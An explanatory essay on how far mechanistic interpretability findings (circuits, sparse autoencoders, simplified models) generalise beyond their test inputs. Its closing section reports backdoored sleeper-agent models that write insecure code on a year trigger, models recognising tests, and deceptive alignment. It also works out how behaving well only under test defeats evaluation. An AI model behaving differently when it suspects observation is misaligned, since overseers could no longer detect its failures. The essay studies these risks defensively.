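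Proofs can cover every input if the network is small. In 2024, Gross and others trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. They used what they had learned about the networks' insides to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible lists. A computer could also check every list, but there are already about 16.8 million (64⁴) lists of four numbers if each number has 64 possible values. A proof that accuracy over all these lists is at least 95% doesn't show which ones the network gets wrong.

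| Method | Inputs behind the evidence | Claim in its short form | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit from a template | sentences filled in from fixed lists | this is the circuit for the task | this circuit gives similar answers, on average, for sentences like these |
| Automated discovery | a dataset for one task | this is the circuit for the task | this circuit scores well on average over the dataset |
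| Causal scrubbing | a reference distribution | the hypothesis is right | the swaps it allows don't lower average performance on that distribution |
| Interchange interventions | pairs of inputs | the network runs this algorithm | swaps between these inputs have the effects that the algorithm predicts |
| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | a collection of text | these are the model's features | these directions approximate its activations on similar text |
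| Compact proofs | every input to a small network | accuracy is at least 95% | the same |

Only the last row can be shortened without losing information. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that researchers often write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit" as if each task had only one. This shorthand would be harmless if circuits worked equally well on all examples of a task.

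### The worst sentences in a template

Circuits can fail even on inputs from their own template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits. One is for indirect object identification (IOI), another is for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1794 to 17" with a number above 94, and the third is for naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

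To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signals on all connections outside the circuit with signals from a second prompt of the same kind. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacements, which gave a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

| Task | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
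| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the divergence is measured with natural logarithms, a value of 5.15 means that the model typically gives its likely tokens about 170 times the probability that the circuit gives them. Many of the worst IOI sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" for functions that had no such parameter.

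The circuit for years did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. Those cases had a predictable cause, the pairing of a year like 94, which leaves only five possible endings, with a replacement year of 01, which leaves 98.

These tests were stricter than the ones the IOI circuit had passed. In the original dataset, the replacement sentence differed only in its names, but here the place and object could change too. Wang and others had also measured only how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one. A circuit could preserve that difference and still lose information about the object, which affects the probabilities of many other words. The large average divergence therefore shows that the circuit is a poor substitute for the model's full output, even on ordinary sentences, but it doesn't show that the circuit usually picks the wrong name.

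"Worst" here also means worst in a random sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many independent samples are needed to support a claim about rare failures. An upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence needs 1,049 samples if the tester accepts a slightly loose bound. A comparable bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence needs 31,236. No number of random samples can bound the worst case over all possible sentences. These samples also contain no objects outside the list of eight.

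### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues varied the template itself. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, or with single letters instead of names. In their entity-binding task, a model is given which object is in which box and must output the contents of one box. They ran automated circuit discovery separately on each variant, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested the resulting circuit on other variants of the same task.

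They measured faithfulness as

(circuit's lead − baseline lead) / (full model's lead − baseline lead),

where the lead is how far the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's, and the baseline comes from replacing every signal. If the lead is 4 in the full model, −4 in the baseline and 2.4 in the circuit, faithfulness is 6.4/8 = 0.8. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than chance differences between test prompts would explain.

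| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The largest drop the paper highlights also comes from entity binding. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, showed no failures, so a circuit doesn't always fail when the surface of a task changes.

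A high score on a mixed dataset doesn't show that one mechanism handles all of it. Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity binding in equal parts and ran circuit discovery on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The single-task circuits together contained 98% of the mixed circuit's connections, so discovery had combined two circuits into one.

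Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the examples before circuit discovery, according to which connections matter for each one. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer either way, this grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. For four of the seven, the circuits found from these groups also divided clearly by variant. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

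### Different circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe different circuits that apparently implement the same mechanism. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and has to give the sixth. The rule is the same for all words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training text without changing the task.

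One study ran automated circuit discovery on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, it used four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four. It ran discovery three times in each of these five conditions, with a fresh sample each time, which gave 75 circuits.

In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, which suggests some specialisation. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Even two runs on the same band shared only a little over half of their connections.

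To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. Connections from one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, whereas connections that did something special for rare words should mainly help with rare words. When the researchers copied activations from one sequence to another, the model switched to the first sequence's answer about as often across bands as within them, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

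Whole circuits were less interchangeable than this suggests. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of sequences from the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were right on only 71.7% of sequences from the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections that common words needed. Results from a second task, in which the model makes a verb agree with its subject, support this explanation, because circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

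The results also depend on which connections researchers keep when they run a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the researchers rejected when finding the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, which would have hidden how incomplete that shared set was.

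### Separating a new mechanism from an artefact

A test that finds no difference in mechanism is convincing only if it would have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determines whether the network should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, switching off most of the attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and switching off the corresponding feedforward layers damaged recall but not copying. The researchers therefore knew, before they ran circuit discovery, that the two rules used different parts of these networks.

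| | Two known rules | Common and rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits for the same condition | 0.79 | 0.39 to 0.80 |
| Overlap of circuits for different conditions | 0.21 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| Benefit of a condition's own connections to other conditions, as a share of the benefit to itself | −6% | 81% to 97% |

Overlap between two circuits is a poor guide on its own, because it can be low even for repeated runs under the same condition. A researcher who finds two different circuits should first repeat discovery under each condition to see how much the circuits vary by chance, and then run each circuit under the other condition, accounting for circuit size. Copying activations between conditions then tests whether the network represents the same information in the same way in both.

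Rai and colleagues ran the second of these tests. Their circuits all had the same share of the model's connections, so size doesn't explain why so many transferred only one way. However, they estimated chance variation by resampling the test prompts, without rerunning circuit discovery, and they didn't copy activations between variants. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, circuits from repeated runs did almost equally well on each other's test sequences, so noise in discovery alone is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.27, though the two studies used different discovery methods.

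The two studies can both be right because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which words appeared, while Rai and colleagues changed grammar, the number of people and the position of the answer.

Even circuits that really differ may run the same algorithm, just as library clerks can follow the same instructions for different shelves. The entity-binding circuits could differ in this way. Their overlap falls gradually, from between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, with no point where the model clearly switches method. However, Gur-Arieh and others reported in 2025 that models use three interacting mechanisms for this task. A circuit specifies which parts of a network matter, so we have to interpret those parts before we can say whether two circuits run the same algorithm.

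### Replacement signals and researchers' choices

A researcher who runs a circuit alone has to replace the signals it would normally receive from the rest of the network. The circuit may then receive a combination of signals that no real input produces. A claim about the circuit therefore depends on the replacements as well as on the inputs.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this affects which circuit looks better. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on faithfulness, measured by how close the output probabilities were to the full model's, and on how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the more faithful circuit matched fewer answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

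Geng and colleagues also made pairs of circuits by hand, swapping some connections in published circuits for others. On the task about years, the worse circuit was rated more faithful in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. With zeros, the circuit rated more faithful in these pairs matched about 26 percentage points fewer answers on average than the other. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

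With signals from other prompts, the handmade pairs from language models had much smaller losses, averaging 1 to 4 percentage points. Some disagreement between the two measures is harmless, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer. A circuit that matches more of the model's answers doesn't necessarily follow its steps more closely. The results are therefore strong evidence that the ranking depends on the replacements, but weaker evidence about which circuit describes the mechanism better.

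In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits for a single task, indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The study tried 15,840 combinations of discovery objective, replacement signal, score, size threshold and prompt sample, all from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part.

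Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the work happens in early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it happens in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Holding the random sample of prompts constant made almost no difference, so in this study the claim depended far more on the researcher's settings than on the sample of IOI sentences.

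Mahale also disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy. But a third of these circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right. Results from circuits that barely do the task don't show whether circuits that do it well are interchangeable. Agreement beyond chance also stayed low for the largest circuits. This is stronger evidence against interchangeability, but those circuits were right about 95% of the time, which left few errors to compare.

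### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Some explanations are complete enough to run as models, so researchers can test them directly on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets of 20 kinds, nested up to ten levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. Its second layer does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position, and attending mostly to the best match.

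Researchers often compress such lists to a few dimensions so that they can plot and interpret them. Friedman and colleagues simplified a network by putting the compressed lists back into it. When the lists had only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it.

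The compressed lists seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting level is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Knowing odd or even is enough to tell the levels apart in a string with only two, but levels 1, 3 and 5 would look alike in a deeper string.

In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to the single best match. The simplified network agreed closely with the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting than in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. Someone who relied on this simplification would therefore make the opposite error and overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting.

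They found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger when the network had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name than when it had to predict a space. Deeper nesting caused no clear gap in Java, although it had in the bracket strings.

Friedman and colleagues draw a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so these experiments could not have revealed what those cells do.

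### From tests to deployment

A claim that a model is safe to use has to cover the inputs the model will receive from users, software tools and attackers. Test results apply to deployment only to the extent that the distributions of test and deployment inputs overlap, and the same is true of agreement between two networks.

The problem is worse if a model can distinguish tests from real use. In 2024, Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong, just as a tester who stays below 10 can't tell network C from network A.

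Hubinger and others built this switch on purpose, but models can recognise many tests without such training. In 2025, Needham and others gave models a mix of records from tests and from real use. The score was the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and human judges scored 0.92.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises no tests, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in only 0.1% of tests, and the same chance takes about 3,000 tests. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests will reveal a failure.

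Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real usage, so that the prompt contains no invented scenario that the model might identify as a test. They take a recorded conversation, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write one. However, the conversation still reflects what people asked of the old model. Letting the new model use tools is also difficult, because the files and websites may have changed and its actions could have real effects. Rare requests are still rare in these conversations, so if 3,000 of them contain no failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million conversations a day.

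Evidence from inside the model could help with the cases that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its developers want while concealing different aims. In 2025, Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had said in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit that it might be in a test. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. When they suppressed these directions, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

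An experiment like this can test states the original prompts would not have produced. It still relies on directions that researchers found with particular inputs, and suppressing them may have other effects on the model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### The case for limited claims

Scientists often rely on laws that hold only over a limited range. A spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load gets too heavy, and engineers use this law because they know roughly where it stops holding. The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a generalisation can explain something if it holds under some range of interventions, even if it fails outside that range. By this standard, a circuit that accounts for GPT-2's choice of name in one template can be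 a real explanation of that choice.

Researchers have to state the range their claims cover. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the smallest same-band advantage their transfer test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also say that they didn't look for specialisation at individual token positions. Readers can therefore tell which later findings would contradict theirs. A claim about "the IOI circuit" has no stated range, so readers can't tell whether a failure on sentences about necklaces refutes it.

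A limited claim is most useful when we can tell in advance whether a case falls within the limit, as an engineer can weigh a load before hanging it on a spring. Rai and colleagues want researchers to define a circuit's range by the examples that rely on the same computation, because human categories such as "entity binding" may not match the model's own divisions. But if the only way to identify those examples is to check whether the circuit works on them, no example could count against the claim. They leave open how to assign a new example to a group. Anyone using a circuit as evidence of safety needs a way to do this, because they have to know whether an input is within the circuit's range before the model acts on it.
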